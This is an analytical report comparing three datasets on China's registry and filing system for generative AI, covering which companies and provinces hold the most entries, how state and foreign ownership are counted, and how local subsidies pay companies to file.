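Qian used more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and based part of her dataset on Trivium China's. She used the newer lists to identify who was developing or deploying models, and the registry to see what kinds of tools the leading developers offered. Her total is consistent with the sum of the registry's generative entries, about 5,080 that November, and the 917 filed services and registered applications at the start of the month. Filings and registrations therefore make up only about 15 per cent of her records.

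Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registry entries from 3,787 organisations, also up to November 2025. Their dataset is the only one of the three that includes recommendation, search and other non-generative algorithms, which make up about 13 per cent of its entries. They found that 76 per cent of the organisations had a single entry.

These studies all start from the CAC's records, and Qian reused some of Trivium China's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

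### Alibaba's 66 entries

| Company | Trivium China, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

Alibaba leads Trivium China's ranking but is missing from Pi and colleagues' top five, most likely because Trivium China adds a subsidiary's entries to its parent's total, while Pi and colleagues count each legal entity separately. Alibaba's 66 entries include some from Cainiao, the shopping site Tmall, the office app DingTalk, the food delivery service Ele.me and the research institute DAMO Academy. The fifth-placed company in Pi and colleagues' ranking has 14 entries, and probably no single Alibaba company has that many.

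Pi and colleagues do not discuss Alibaba's absence, but Tencent's figures support this explanation. Tencent and its subsidiaries had 52 entries in April 2025. Seven months later, Tencent alone had 33, although the number of generative entries in the registry had grown by more than half since April.

Trivium China's ranking also leaves out the state telecoms companies. China Mobile has 41 entries, which would put it third.

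Pi and colleagues conclude that a small number of established firms lead the industry, followed by many small ones. The established firms do have the most entries each, but the top five hold only 105 of the 5,822 entries, less than 2 per cent. In Trivium China's data, the top five hold about 6 per cent, even with subsidiaries grouped and the telecoms companies included. An organisation with one entry may be an Alibaba subsidiary or a large company in another industry rather than a small firm. Trivium China found 2,353 company names and guessed that they belonged to about 2,000 separate companies.

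The number of entries a company has is a poor measure of its technical ability. DeepSeek has three in Trivium China's data and two in the registry, and the third is probably its filed service. NetEase, a games and internet company, has 37 because it runs many apps, but Trivium China knew of nothing particularly revolutionary in NetEase's AI work.

Trivium China tried to identify the more advanced developers by counting only tools that other businesses can build on. That left 1,104 entries from roughly 650 companies. This is a better filter, but it can still include companies that sell access to a lightly modified copy of someone else's model. Trivium China suspects that most of the 971 entries with "large model" in their names are such copies.

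Qian used the registry to compare what companies build. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent have entries for many uses, and all four offer virtual humans, such as presenters for live shopping broadcasts. DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept to general text models. New entries from the leading developers slowed in 2025, but Qian does not think their work slowed, because they were improving models they had already filed, which adds no entries.

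### Private, state-linked and foreign owners

Private Chinese companies account for most entries. Trivium China linked 834 entries (22 per cent) to the state and 19 (0.5 per cent) to foreign multinationals, which leaves about 77 per cent. Qian found that private companies had led the development and deployment of models since 2023.

Trivium China's 22 per cent figure overstates how much the state controls, because it counts a company as state-linked even if a state investment fund holds only a small stake. Trivium China counted Huawei and ByteDance as private, though it expects some readers to disagree. The lists leave out military systems and the tools that state-owned companies use internally, so the figure also misses part of the state's own use of AI.

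The telecoms companies are the most active state-owned enterprises. Trivium China counts 41 entries for China Mobile, 38 for China Telecom and 6 for China Unicom. It puts their total at 75, but these figures add up to 85. Qian's counts are lower, at three models for China Mobile and five for China Telecom, because she counted models in the newer lists. She also found five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer service assistants from state-controlled banks.

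The organisation named in an entry may not have done most of the work. For example, state media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek had helped to develop PetroChina's Kunlun model for the oil and gas industry. Trivium China thinks more highly of the state research institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates have at least 30 entries, including Zidong Taichu.

The foreign share of 0.5 per cent applies to the algorithm registry, not the approved services. All 19 foreign entries have the registry's long numbers, so none appears to be a filed service. They belong to 13 companies. Canva, an Australian design platform, has five and is the only one that offers a tool for other businesses to build on. Most of the other companies' tools support an existing business, as with IKEA's shopping assistant and a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about equipment manuals.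 Foreign companies can also complete filings, as Mercedes-Benz, Samsung and Apple have.

The foreign share also depends on how researchers define a foreign company. Xiaobing, which Pi and colleagues rank fifth with 14 entries, began as part of Microsoft. Trivium China could not tell whether Microsoft was still involved and left Xiaobing out of its foreign count. Adding those 14 entries would raise the foreign share to almost 1 per cent.

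### Industry labels from DeepSeek

Trivium China used DeepSeek to assign each entry to one industry, then reviewed 500 of the labels, about 13 per cent. It judged them fairly accurate but gave no error rate. DeepSeek put 1,114 entries under multimedia and 939 under general-purpose AI, together about 55 per cent of the total. Education was next with 222 and healthcare had 203, a gap small enough that labelling errors could have reversed their order.

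Trivium China treats the two largest categories as basic technology and concludes that competition has not yet spread much to industry-specific applications. The category labels are weak evidence for this, because the multimedia category includes face-swapping and voice-changing apps, which most people would call applications, and DeepSeek could choose only one category for each product, even if several fit.

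### Five provinces

Beijing has 1,060 of the entries in Trivium China's data, Guangdong 735, Shanghai 616, Zhejiang 381 and Jiangsu 186. These five have just under 80 per cent of the total, and the first three have 64 per cent. In Qian's later figures, the same five have over 80 per cent and the top three have over 60 per cent. Gansu has two entries and Xinjiang has one. State-linked projects make up a large share of the entries in some places with few, including three of the five in Inner Mongolia and four of the seven in Jilin.

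These figures show where the companies' legal entities are, which may not be where the developers or users are. Ele.me's entry has a Shanghai number, though its parent, Alibaba, is based in Zhejiang. One of Amazon's two entries has a number from Ningxia, a north-western region with only seven entries.

Counting only filed services, Beijing's share fell from 44 per cent (51 of 117) on the CAC's first official list to 27 per cent (201 of 748) at the end of 2025. It was still 27 per cent in late February 2026, when the city had 216 filed services, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

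Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that Shanghai had 60 filed services at the end of 2024, the second-highest number in the country. Guangdong therefore probably ranks second in Trivium China's data because of its many registry entries.

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the city's share of filed models at 30 per cent, and at 35 per cent once its 147 registered applications are included. The national totals that MLex reported for the end of 2025 give lower shares of 27 and 29 per cent. The city published its figures four days before MLex's report, so it may have used older and smaller national totals.

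Beijing, the leading city for filings, classifies 121 of its 201 filed models as general-purpose and 80 as industry-specific. It reports that developers built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109, more than half, from models that had already been filed. This split is the best available evidence of how many filings involve a new model, though Beijing does not define independent development and other provinces may have a different mix.

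### Headquarters, talent and subsidies

Trivium China says the concentration exists because the leading AI companies have their offices in these provinces. Qian also points to talent and economic strength, but gives more weight to local subsidies. Dozens of cities in the five provinces pay a one-off reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays for registry entries too, up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

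These rewards are large for a small company. Qian notes that the Shanghai start-up MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's reward. Fine-tuning usually costs much less than training a model from scratch, so the reward could exceed the cost of developing a modest product.

Local governments also help companies through the procedure. In autumn 2025, Xuhui District issued a tender offering up to 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to give local companies at least 40 coaching sessions on filing and 20 on registration. The district wanted every company that should file to do so. Beijing offers one-to-one guidance and credits it with cutting the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press.

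Some subsidies go to the customer instead. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area offers local organisations "model vouchers" for up to half the cost of AI services, with a limit of 5 million yuan, according to its guide *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. Shenzhen's industry bureau covers up to 30 per cent, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year for each company. Both schemes require the model to have completed filing with the CAC, so a filing can help a provider win customers.

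Rewards for filing cannot explain how the clusters began. All three Shanghai organisations among the first eight reported approvals were in Xuhui, according to Sun (2023). The district became Shanghai's first designated AI cluster in 2017, six years before generative AI services had to file. Earlier government support may have helped to attract these organisations.

Rewards are also spreading beyond the leading provinces. In December 2025, Chongqing's economic and information technology commission announced a reward of 500,000 yuan for a company's first generative AI filing, too late to affect any of the three datasets.

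Subsidies are more likely to affect how many filings a company makes and which of its subsidiaries makes them. Haizhu District in Guangzhou also encourages companies that already hold a national filing to open new subsidiaries, by paying up to 60 per cent of a new subsidiary's rent, with a cap of 800,000 yuan a year, according to the trade news site Laoyaoba.

Qian suspects that some entries come from companies that chose their location for the reward money. None of the three studies compares filings before and after a reward changed, or follows companies that moved, so the size of the effect is unknown. But many local governments cite their number of models as a sign of innovation, and where they pay for filings, that number partly reflects their own spending.

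### 1,509 models and 439 filings

China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, out of 3,755 worldwide, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The CAC had counted only 439 filed services by the end of June. The larger figure came from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. China Daily does not explain how the models were counted, but the figure could be so much higher for several reasons.

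Different versions of the same model probably account for much of the gap. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, and three entries cover all ten. The Shanghai start-up StepFun released 11 models within ten months of 2024, according to Xinmin Weekly, while Shanghai as a whole had 60 filed services at the end of that year.

Many other models were exempt as research, internal or overseas systems, and some were probably still under review in July 2025. The 439 filed services also include fine-tuned models that a count of new releases might omit. The difference of 1,070 therefore doesn't measure how many models the CAC had refused or companies were running without permission.
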